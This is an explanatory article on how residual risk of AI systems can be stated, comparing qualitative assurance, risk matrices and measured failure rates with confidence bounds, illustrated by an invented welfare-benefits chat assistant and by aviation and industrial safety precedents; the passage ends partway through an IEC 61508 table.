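# Residual risk quantification for AI systems: failure rates, qualitative assurance and what regulators accept

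## What residual risk is and how it can be stated

Residual risk, a term used in product safety, is the risk that remains after a system's safeguards are in place. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, states that every product carries some residual risk, and warns that the public tends to understand "safe" as protected from all hazards. Since some risk always remains, somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable, which requires knowing how large it is.

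A provider of an AI system can describe the size of the residual risk in words, such as "residual risk is low", which is a qualitative assurance statement, or it can give a failure rate. A failure is an output or action that meets a written definition of unacceptable behaviour, and the failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of exposure, measured in units such as decisions, conversations or miles. Some people in AI governance argue that providers should report the rate, as some other industries do. As of December 2026, some rules point towards figures, others still accept words, and some leave out generative AI altogether, so it is less clear whether regulators increasingly reject qualitative statements, as those people also argue.

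### From hazard to residual risk

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts the vocabulary of product safety to AI. It is a draft European standard (prEN 18228) that went out to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The draft defines risk by two components, the probability of harm and its severity.

Suppose a national agency runs a language-model chat assistant that advises people on welfare benefits. (The agency and its figures are invented.) A hazard is a potential source of harm, and one hazard here is wrong advice about who qualifies. A woman who looks after her disabled son asks whether she can claim a carer's payment, and the assistant wrongly tells her she can't. She has now been exposed to the hazard but has not yet lost anything, and the draft's term for this is a hazardous situation. If she believes the answer and never applies, she misses out on money she was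 entitled to, and that loss is the harm.

Definitions of harm differ on whether it includes lost money. *AI Risk Management* limits harm to injury or damage to health and interference with fundamental rights, so the missing payment would count only if it fell under one of those. The *Risk Lexicon* (2021), the glossary of the UK's product safety regulator, OPSS, defines harm more broadly and includes economic loss and even the failure to deliver a benefit.

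ISO/IEC also divide probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the carer's payment, these are how many carers ask, how often the assistant answers wrongly, and how many of the misinformed carers find out in time, perhaps because they also ask a charity. Two agencies could run the same assistant, with the same errors, and carry different risks because one telephones everyone the assistant turns away.

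Risk controls are the measures a provider takes to remove hazards or reduce risks. ISO/IEC rank safer design first, guards second and information for users last, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. VDE, the German electrotechnical association, describes the same hierarchy in the European standard. In the assistant's safer design, the language model only collects the facts, and the agency's existing eligibility calculator works out entitlement. A second program acts as a guard by comparing every refusal with the calculator's result and sending any mismatch to a human adviser. Users also see a notice on the screen that only a formal application leads to a decision.

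The risk that remains after these safeguards is the residual risk. For this hazard, the model may still record a fact wrongly, such as the son's age. The calculator then returns a wrong answer, and the guard detects no mismatch.

The assistant could also leak one claimant's details to another, or mishandle a message from a suicidal user. The draft standard therefore has separate evaluations, with separate criteria, for individual residual risks and for overall residual risk. Even if each risk is acceptable on its own, the combined risk can still be unacceptable. Controls also interact: having advisers catch wrong refusals creates a queue, and a claimant waiting in it can miss a deadline. According to VDE, the provider may not put the system on the market if the overall residual risk is unacceptable.

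### The same risk, stated three ways

Suppose the agency tested the assistant without its controls and found 45 wrongful refusals in 5,000 conversations, or 0.9%. With the controls in place, it found 6 in another 5,000, or 0.12%.

The agency could report this in a sentence: "The residual risk of wrong eligibility advice is low." This has some value, because it tells a regulator that the agency has thought about the hazard and accepts what remains. But "low" could mean ten misinformed carers a year or ten thousand, and it is hard to think of an event that would show the statement to be false. Words are more useful when they are tied to figures. OPSS accept a probability of harm as a number, as a term such as high, medium or low, or as both, and give the example of "very high" for anything above 50%.

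A risk matrix separates the two components of risk. IADC's *Risk Owner*, a page in the drilling industry's lexicon, carries a definition from a petroleum security standard: a "tool for ranking and displaying components of risk in an array". AI researchers use such ratings as well. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) takes biased output from a language model as a hazard and turns it into a risk by attaching a severity, "critical", and a likelihood. The agency's matrix might look like this:

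| Likelihood | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Medium | High | High |
| Occasional | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare | Low | Low | Medium |

The agency rates the loss of a carer's payment as moderate harm. It rated the likelihood as "occasional" before the controls and now rates it as "rare", which lowers the risk from medium to low. A regulator can see how the agency ranks this hazard against its others, and that the controls lowered its rating.

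The regulator cannot see where "rare" begins. According to the lexicon's definition, risk matrices are "user defined", so the same test data can produce different ratings. If the boundary is 1 conversation in 500, the controls reduced the hazard from medium to low. If it is 1 in 100, the hazard was already low before the controls, and if it is 1 in 1,000, the hazard is still medium after them.

Or the agency could write:

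> In 6 of 5,000 conversations drawn at random from September 2026, version 4.2 of the assistant told a user that they did not qualify for a benefit when they did, a failure rate of 0.12% per conversation. The 95% upper confidence bound is 0.24%, below the acceptance criterion of 0.5% fixed before the test. The result covers adults asking in English about carer's and housing benefits.

The acceptance criterion is the highest residual risk allowed. The agency computes the upper confidence bound from the test data, using a method whose result falls below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. The agency needs this bound because the number of failures depends partly on chance, and another 5,000 conversations might have contained three or ten failures instead of six.

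A regulator can calculate from these figures that a million conversations a year would produce about 1,200 wrongful refusals at the observed rate and about 2,400 at the upper bound. The regulator can also ask whether the 0.5% limit is acceptable, since it would permit 5,000. An outsider could draw a fresh sample and show that the agency is wrong. But a failure rate measures only the probability part of risk, so the agency still has to describe separately how bad a wrongful refusal is.

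### What a rate has to specify

The agency's statement is long because each part of it can change the number. For example, the rate depends on the unit of exposure. If a conversation contains eight answers on average, the same six failures come to 0.015% per answer. If a claimant holds five conversations a year and failures occur at random, about 0.6% of claimants get at least one wrongful refusal each year. All of these figures are correct, but a provider who wanted to look good would report the rate per answer. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* uses the term "risk hacking" for the related danger that providers who quantify their own risk could move their systems into a more lightly regulated class under the EU's AI Act.

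The failure rate also depends on how failure is defined. Evaluators must decide, for example, whether to count a wrong deadline, or a refusal that the assistant corrects two messages later. The count might be 6 under one definition and 30 under another. If two reviewers using the same definition cannot agree on the count, the rate reflects the reviewers' judgment as much as the assistant's performance.

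A failure rate also applies to only one version of one system. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking evidence about AI systems to deployment decisions, argues that evaluators should assess the configured system, meaning the model and its prompts, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. If parliament changes the carer's payment and nobody updates the calculator, the assistant's failure rate jumps even though the model is unchanged. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, want evaluators to record access dates, inference settings and the verbatim system prompt as well as the model's name, because even minor changes to a prompt may alter a safety judgement. The owner of a system may not know that it has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point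 out that many applications depend on models that other companies maintain and can update without notice.

The last element is the operating domain, which is the users, inputs and conditions that the claim covers. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a railway example. A system that detects a person on the tracks with a sensitivity of 99.9999% misses at most one case in a million *in the expected operating environment*. The figure may not hold on a line with more fog. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat the domain as part of the claim rather than as a caveat added afterwards, which seems right. The agency's 0.12% covers only adults writing in English about two benefits, so it gives no information about pensions.

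### Figures that resemble a failure rate

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. If 97% of the assistant's answers are right, the other 3% include both out-of-date phone numbers and wrongful refusals, which count equally. An update that fixed hundreds of phone numbers but added a few dozen wrongful refusals could still raise accuracy.

A benchmark score is a result on a standard set of test items. It may well be a rate, but it is measured on the benchmark's prompts, not those the public writes. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. They note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm, because the relationship between the scale and real outcomes is unknown.

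A calculation by Yu and colleagues shows that estimating risk takes more than a benchmark score. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in a benchmark. To estimate the yearly legal cost for a medium-sized platform, they multiplied that rate by four figures from outside the benchmark: the share of queries that are relevant attacks (about 1%), the share of infringements that end in litigation (about 0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million), and average damages (about $31,600). The result is roughly $10,000. The inputs are rough, and they offer the result only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

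Incident counts have no denominator. US regulators collect reports of crashes involving automated driving, and Lin and colleagues observe that an operator with more miles on the road has more opportunities to appear in them. Companies also differ in how much they learn about crashes, and one crash can generate several reports. AI incident counts in general also lack a denominator. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) includes the whole population of deployments from which the incidents come in its data requirements, because harm counts cannot be converted into rates without it. Counts also tend to be too low, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats public incident databases, which gather news reports, as a lower bound on harm. For the benefits assistant, that bound could be very low, because a carer whom the assistant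 has wrongly turned away does not know about the error and so has no reason to complain.

Harm rates are different again, because a failure may hurt nobody. Srivastava links the two for one kind of failure and one unit of exposure:

$$E[L_F \mid A] = P(F \mid A)\times P(H \mid F, A)\times E[S \mid H, F, A]$$

Here *A* is the configured system, *F* a failure, *H* the harm that follows from it after the controls have acted, and *S* the severity of that harm. The left-hand side is the expected loss from such failures. For the assistant, the probability of failure is 0.0012 per conversation. Suppose a quarter of the people it wrongly refuses never apply, and each of them loses €900. The expected loss is then 0.0012 × 0.25 × €900 = €0.27 per conversation, or €270,000 per million conversations. The failure rate is 12 in 10,000 conversations and the harm rate is 3 in 10,000. If an agency telephoned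 everyone the assistant refused, the harm rate would fall but the failure rate would stay the same.

Srivastava presents the formula as an identity, not as a validated forecasting model. Each factor needs its own evidence, and evidence for the middle one may be the hardest to get because, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* notes, the relationship between individual failures and accidents is not obvious. The formula also leaves out harm that occurs without a failure, such as when a fraudster uses correct advice to word a false claim. It also requires severity to be measurable on a scale, as lost money is. Srivastava assesses harms without such a scale, such as lost dignity, separately and never folds them into a composite score.

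### A number with no unit

An example from Lee and colleagues shows what can go wrong with a score. They write about the safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To illustrate statistical reasoning, they describe an AI system for process analysis with a "risk score" of 0.18, based on testing and field data. The organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment because the score is below its risk threshold of 0.25.

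A residual risk score of 0.18 needs a unit. If it is the probability of failure per decision, nearly one decision in five goes wrong. It could instead be the probability of one serious accident in a year, which is a very different risk. If it is an average of questionnaire answers, it is not a probability. Without a unit, nobody can work out what to expect from the next thousand decisions if the score is right, or what would show that it is wrong. The score then looks like a measurement but tells the reader no more than "residual risk is low". OPSS say that even an expert's guess should come with a rationale and an estimate of its uncertainty.

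The example is only a sketch, and Lee and colleagues' own case study is better. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, but in a pilot an AI model replaced one of them. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time on average and pairs of one human and the AI 2.8%, against a limit of 5%. A reader can check these figures because they have an event, a denominator and a comparison. A rate of 2.8% is between five and six of the 200 tenders. If each tender counts as one independent observation, the 95% upper confidence bound on even five in 200 is about 5.2%, slightly over the limit, so 200 tenders were too few to show that the pilot met its criterion. Lee and colleagues ran their own statistical tests and considered the limit met. The disagreement may depend on what the 2.8% averages over.

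## The argument for reporting failure rates

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone who judges a residual risk acceptable must compare its level with a criterion.
2. Words do not fix a level.
3. Providers can measure the failure rates of AI systems well enough for the figures to be useful.
4. Reporting these rates improves decisions.

Therefore, providers should report failure rates.

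Whether premise 3 is true depends on how many tests a provider can run, whether evaluators can reliably recognise a failure, and whether test results hold once the public uses the system. It may be true of only some systems. Premises 1 and 2 do not depend on premise 3, but premise 4 does, because a badly measured rate would not help anyone decide.

### The proposal from Linz and TÜV AUSTRIA

Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) make this argument in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a response to a draft of the EU's AI Act. They complain that the draft demands a huge volume of documentation but sets no testable level of quality. Hochreiter heads the machine learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz, Nessler managed research at a software centre in nearby Hagenberg, and Doms led AI services at TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company.

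Advocates of reporting failure rates insist on statistics because of how machine learning works. A programmer who writes a function by hand knows what it should do and can sometimes prove that it does so. In a deep learning model, an optimisation process sets millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can work out the model's behaviour from them. The model may handle three or four inputs correctly and fail on another that lies among them. To find out how often it fails, testers have to run it on randomly chosen cases and count the failures.

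Nessler and colleagues compare such a model to a knife developed on apples, broccoli and ripe melons but later found not to cut one variety of apple. A buyer would want to know how likely the knife is to fail on a vegetable when someone cooks at home in Europe. That likelihood would probably be different in a commercial kitchen or a household in China.

They therefore ask for a precise definition of the application domain, their term for the operating domain. Nobody can list every possible input with its probability, so the definition describes how a tester would draw one random case at a time. It has to be clear enough for informed outsiders to understand it the same way.

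Nessler and colleagues also ask for minimum performance requirements that come from a risk analysis. The analysis determines how rare a failure has to be, and the developers build the model to meet that target. Conventional risk management, by contrast, usually takes the likelihood of a failure as given.

Finally, they want a statistically valid test of those requirements on independent random samples from the domain. No information about the samples may reach the training data or the engineers. This rules out a fixed test set for certification, because developers would have a commercial reason to use any knowledge of it. They are also sceptical of rules about training data, since a representative training set does not guarantee a fair model, and they think fairness too has to be measured on the finished model. They consider human oversight, logging and protection against attacks important,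 but secondary to this test.

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, turns the proposal into an audit method. In one example, a system checks painted metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red. If it classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it scores 80% on a random sample but 50% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. The benefits assistant could likewise have a low overall failure rate while failing almost everyone in a small group of claimants.

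Reporting a failure rate with a confidence bound shows whether a test provides enough evidence that a system meets a criterion. Suppose a system must be right more than 90% of the time, and it gets 94 of 100 test cases right. That is not enough evidence, because the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 11.5%, above the 10% allowed. If it gets 188 of 200 right, which is also 94%, the bound falls to 9.6% and the system passes.

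This method still depends on a written definition of the domain, and Schweighofer and colleagues rely on how an "average informed user" would understand it, an idea they take from law. They also accept that some requirements, such as a user's ability to step in and control the system, cannot be quantified and need qualitative evaluation. The proposal also does not cover every use of a chatbot. Nessler and colleagues think that testers can measure how an assistant responds to typical first prompts, but that random prompts do not predict what a user can extract by deliberately searching for a bad answer.

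### Who gains from the argument

TÜV AUSTRIA would gain from a law that required statistical testing. Its audit catalogue dates back to *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), and Nessler and colleagues describe the resulting certificate as the only one on the market that covers the quality of the finished product as well as the development process. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Austria’s first AI testing and qualification hub* describes a joint venture, TRUSTIFAI, as having a catalogue of about 300 criteria and the skills to support a future Austrian AI authority. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) also says in its marketing that 80% of AI projects fail, but that is a different measure from the rate of harmful outputs.

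Vendors of risk-scoring tools also have an interest in this argument, since a duty to report numbers creates demand for their products. That is a reason to check what a vendor's number measures, though it does not make the argument wrong. Providers have the opposite interest, because a qualitative statement takes almost no work to write.

### How people read "unlikely"

Premise 2 has experimental evidence behind it, much of it from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a fixed table of phrases in its reports, in which "unlikely" means a probability below 33% and "very likely" one above 90%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that tested whether the public understands the phrases this way. It covered 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. Participants read eight sentences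 from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. In every sample, they took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

One group in the survey could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers beside each phrase, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's estimates were closer to the official meanings and varied less, and speakers of different languages in that group agreed more with each other.

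*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar experiment with 924 people and sentences from US intelligence reports. The official guidelines for those reports define "very unlikely" as 5–20%. Participants gave the range they thought the writers meant, and the researchers calculated how much it overlapped with the official one. For example, an answer of 1–15% shares 10 percentage points with the official range, out of the 19 that the two ranges cover together, which is an overlap of 53%.

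| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range |
|---|---|
| Phrase only | 32% |
| Phrase with a link to the table | 39% |
| Phrase with a pop-up showing the range | 40% |
| Phrase with the range in brackets | 66% |

More than half of the people who had a link to the table never clicked on it, so a provider who defines "low" in an appendix should not expect people to look up the definition. Statements about residual risk usually need negative phrases such as "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and participants disagreed more about these than about "likely" and "very likely". The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for the negative phrases and 13 for the positive ones.

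These participants were members of the public reading single sentences, whereas a regulator has a whole file and can ask the provider what "low" means. But expertise may not help much. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to attach particular numbers to particular phrases but still vary just as much when the context changes. Neither experiment tested the phrase "residual risk is low", which probably leaves even more room for disagreement because it combines probability with severity.

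The available phrases are also too coarse for many AI failures. The lowest one in the IPCC's table, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below 1%. The benefits assistant's failure rates with and without its controls are both below 1%, as is the agency's limit. The same phrase describes all three figures, so a reader can't tell from it whether the controls worked or whether the assistant met the limit.

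The experiments support using numbers, but those numbers need not be measured failure rates. Budescu recommends keeping the phrases and always printing a range beside them, and an expert can supply a range without running a test. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that did something similar from 2004 to 2011, with entries such as "very unlikely (1/10)". Its members resisted at first, partly because the numbers might look scientifically measured. They got used to it, and the unit's head reported that people paid more attention to the analysts' judgements. Someone could therefore accept premise 2 and ask only for numerical estimates from experts. If premise 3 holds, a measured rate adds evidence that the figure is right.

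### How risk matrices misrank risks

A provider that uses a risk matrix instead of a phrase may still compare risks poorly, even though the matrix looks more exact. Cox (2008) analysed the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can get the same rating, and two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions made with a matrix can be worse than random. Many AI systems probably fit this pattern, with many trivial errors and a few serious ones.

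Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, works through an example from Cox's research. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency category, so the size of a single spill decides the rating. The first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. But five ounces an hour is 52.5 pounds a week, so the first leak spills more than five times as much fuel as the second.

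The same thing can happen with the benefits assistant. Suppose "frequent" starts at 1 conversation in 50 and "rare" ends at 1 in 500. In 1 conversation in 40, the assistant gives an outdated phone number, which costs the user €4 in wasted calls. The agency's matrix rates this frequent, minor harm as medium and wrongful refusals, which are rare and moderate, as low. Yet the expected loss per conversation is €0.10 from the outdated phone numbers and €0.27 from the refusals.

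Failure rates alone would put these two hazards in the same wrong order, since 2.5% is far more than 0.12%. Cox's analysis is therefore a reason to report severity as well as the rate. Krisper, who would abandon risk matrices altogether, proposes estimating a range for each input and simulating the possible losses, which involves much more than reporting a failure rate. Krisper's research group is developing a tool for quantitative risk assessment.

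Misranking also happens in practice. The Society of Petroleum Engineers summarised a study of 30 papers that presented risk matrices as best practice. According to the summary, in most of the papers' matrices, some red cells, which mean "unacceptable", carried less risk than some yellow ones.

Even so, a matrix might be worth having if it helped people understand risks. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, observe that most criticism of matrices is theoretical and that few researchers have tested how people use them. In two randomised experiments with 2,699 participants, they found that matrices did not always work better than a short text. Axis labels that grow in proportion to the risk, such as 1, 5, 25 and 125, made the matrices easier to understand. Cambridge's Winton Centre reports in a leaflet that coloured cells bias decisions, because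 people prefer to move a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people, who are the most likely to use matrices, were also the most likely to do this.

The best defence of matrices is that they need little data. A provider without usable measurements has no basis for a calculation, and a matrix may then be a reasonable way to record its judgement. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* argues that qualitative rankings can reverse the true order or hide large differences. It therefore rejects the view that they are better in a crisis because they are simpler, more transparent and more likely to be used. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, while Krisper advises giving them up.

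### Do figures improve decisions?

*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) argues that standard metrics let people compare systems. US law, for instance, limits how many kilowatt hours a refrigerator of a given size may use in a year, and a regulator can check any model against the limit. The AI proposals the paper reviewed mostly prescribed processes and documentation instead.

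Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM want numbers to complement qualitative assessment. Similarly, a doctor orders blood tests but also asks how the patient feels, and the answer may suggest a test that nobody had planned. They also note that fairness alone has more than 70 metrics, so a provider required to report "a number" could easily choose a flattering one.

This is a plausible case for premise 4, but the evidence is indirect. Wintle and colleagues showed that people understand probabilities better when they see numbers, but not that regulators make better decisions when they have failure rates. Providers may also distort a rate once they have a target to meet.

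*Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023), a law review article, raises a deeper objection to premises 1 and 4. It argues that risk regulation usually tries to fix a technology so that people can use it, and neglects the possibility that they should not use it at all. Premise 1 has this bias because comparing a level with a criterion assumes that the system may run once it is good enough. Some claimants might object to a machine judging their entitlement even if it were wrong only once in 10,000 conversations, and a lower failure rate would not address that objection.

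Kaminski also argues that risk regulation works best on harms that are easy to quantify. A regulator can set a limit for a toxic chemical more easily than it can require an AI system to be fair. Crashes, wrong doses of medicine and clearly erroneous decisions are easier to count than harms to dignity or autonomy. The draft AI Act required testing against "probabilistic thresholds", and Kaminski asks how anyone could apply that to dignity. If regulators concentrate on what they can count, they may overlook other harms. Kaminski's example is the US nuclear regulator, which refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

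Numbers can also make a policy choice look technical, a problem that the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the "science charade". US regulators used a conversion factor of 100 to estimate from animal studies how much of a carcinogen people could safely eat. The factor looked like a scientific result, but it was a policy decision. The agency's limit of 0.5% is also a policy decision, because no statistical method can determine how many carers can acceptably lose a payment.

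Advocates of failure rates can reply that publishing a threshold makes this choice visible. A carers' charity that thinks 0.5% is too high can demand 0.1% instead. An agency that writes "low" has made the same choice, but outsiders cannot see what it was. This reply succeeds as a defence of numbers against words, because outsiders can learn more about an agency's policy from a threshold than from the word "low".

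The reply is weaker as a defence of relying on thresholds. Setting the limit is only one of the choices. Others include how to define failure and how to sample, as the red and blue parts show. The factor of 100 was also a number, so expressing a decision as a number does not prevent people from mistaking it for science. Wagner found that most lay people, including elected officials, cannot tell the policy from the science in such decisions.

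Who sets the threshold also matters. Kaminski objects that the draft AI Act left contested policy decisions to private standards bodies. Schweighofer and colleagues would base the strictness of the statistical test on the residual risk that developers are willing to bear, but the carer, not the developer, loses the money if the benefits assistant fails.

Premise 1 therefore holds only after someone with the authority has decided that the system may be used if it is safe enough, and only for failures people can define. Premise 4 is most plausible when the provider publishes its reasons along with the rate. For the benefits assistant, the agency would have to explain why it chose 0.5% over 0.1%, give separate results for carers, and describe the harms it did not count, such as the humiliation of having to argue with a machine about a disabled child.

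## What aviation, industrial control, drugs and cloud services report

People who want AI providers to report failure rates often point to other industries. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that an authority set an acceptable failure probability for an AI system, and that a statistical test then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. They present aviation as proof that this can work for very complex systems.

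Drug companies and cloud providers mostly report counts of actual events, while aircraft makers and builders of industrial safety systems mostly report figures calculated from the known failure rates of parts. Those aircraft makers and builders usually give no rate for software, which is the part that most resembles AI.

| Industry | What gets a number | Unit | Main evidence | What process or judgement covers |
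|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Dangerous equipment failures | Flight hour | Calculation from component data | Software errors, pilot errors |
| Industrial control | Failure of a safety function | Demand or hour | Calculation from component data | Most software faults |
| Drugs | Side effects | Person treated | Trials, later studies and reports | Whether the benefit justifies the harm |
| Cloud services | Downtime, failed requests | Minute or request | Live monitoring | Whether the answers are right |

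### Aviation's one in a billion

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ties each severity of failure to a maximum probability. The current version is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

| Severity | Typical effect | How rare it must be | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 10⁻³ or less |
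| Major | Much smaller safety margins | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

The limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the aircraft's systems caused 10% of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, so all its catastrophic system failures together had to stay below one in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

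$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives the limit another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If none of 100 possible catastrophic failures should happen in that time, the limit for each is again about 10⁻⁹ per hour. But Rushby points out that manufacturers now build thousands of aircraft of one type. With 5,000 aircraft and every failure at its limit, the same arithmetic gives about 50 catastrophes over the life of the fleet. The FAA kept the value because safety in service has been acceptable, and warns that it is not a goal or expectation for accident rates.

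Engineers calculate the figure rather than flying a billion hours to check it before an aircraft enters service. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a second fault occurs once in a million flight hours. The second fault is catastrophic only if the hidden one is already present, so engineers multiply the two probabilities to get 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent, so engineers also look for a fire, a leak or a maintenance mistake that could cause both.

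The FAA does not allow any single failure to lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. In other cases, it does not require a calculation. Engineering judgement and a good record on similar aircraft may suffice for a major failure, and a qualitative assessment may suffice even for a catastrophic one if the system is simple and conventional. The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment, such as emergency lighting, from the probability limits. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to work out the probabilities.

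### Aircraft software has a level, not a rate

For software, manufacturers follow DO-178C, industry guidelines that the FAA recognises, and assign each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst consequence of its failure. *DO-178C Guidance*, by the testing-tool vendor Rapita Systems, lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E. The objectives concern how people plan, write, review and test the software. At level A, for instance, tests written from the requirements must exercise the decisions in the code thoroughly, which also exposes code that no requirement calls for.

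Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote a warning from DO-178C that meeting the objectives for a software level does not establish a failure rate for the software. The failure rate printed beside each level in tables like Rapita Systems' is the limit for failure of the aircraft function, though it is easily mistaken for the software's own rate. Rapita's *Introduction to DO-178C* acknowledges that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

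Aviation sets a numerical limit of 10⁻⁹ for a function such as flight control, but nobody verifies the software's share of it numerically. Levy and Perl are therefore only partly right to cite the limit and DO-178 together as one quantitative method.

Rushby asks why more evidence that software is correct should make it suitable for functions that must fail less often. One answer, from earlier reliability research, is that the software may be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Each extra check makes perfection more likely. Since perfect software never fails,

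$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{imperfect})$$

Suppose engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a program has a dangerous flaw, and expect a flawed version to fail once in 10,000 uses. The probability of failure on any one use is then 1 in 10 million.

This reasoning does not apply to the benefits assistant. It gave six wrongful refusals in 5,000 conversations, so it is certainly imperfect, and only its failure rate remains to be estimated. The same is true of most language models. Aviation is a poor precedent for measuring software failures, but its reason for doing without a measured rate does not apply to AI.

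### The 737 MAX

Rushby reported in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error. He also noted that most software errors come from wrong requirements rather than from code that fails to meet them. Wrong software requirements later contributed to two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

Boeing added a program called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. According to Insurance Journal (2019), Boeing did this to meet FAA rules on safe handling as an aircraft approaches a stall. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it back up, and MCAS reset and pushed it down again. Both aircraft crashed, killing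 all 346 people aboard.

The FAA (2022) listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the aircraft's trim among the safety issues. In each case the software did what Boeing had specified, so a tester who counted only departures from the specification as failures would have found none.

Boeing's safety analysis used the severity classes to rate an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it quickly. A major failure is allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not cover it. The frequency limit for MCAS therefore depended on a judgement about pilots, and the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors. Reuters reported that an international review panel found that the certification documents had not evaluated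 MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". The panel also thought the FAA had delegated too much of the certification to Boeing, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, as a US House committee disclosed in December 2019. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash. This counts against the assumption that regulators with better numbers will make better decisions.

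### Safety integrity levels in industrial control

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that stops a press when a worker's hand is in the way. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, says it generally covers everything except avionics and medical equipment. Its approach, new in the 1990s, was to have engineers quantify the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable, where previously they had tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong.

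Take a fuel tank with an automatic shut-off. (The figures are invented.) Without the shut-off, the tank would overflow once a year, and the operator has decided to tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The shut-off may therefore fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to act, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This puts it at safety integrity level (SIL) 3:

| SIL | Probability of failure per demand, for functions that rarely act | Probability of dangerous failure per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
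|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

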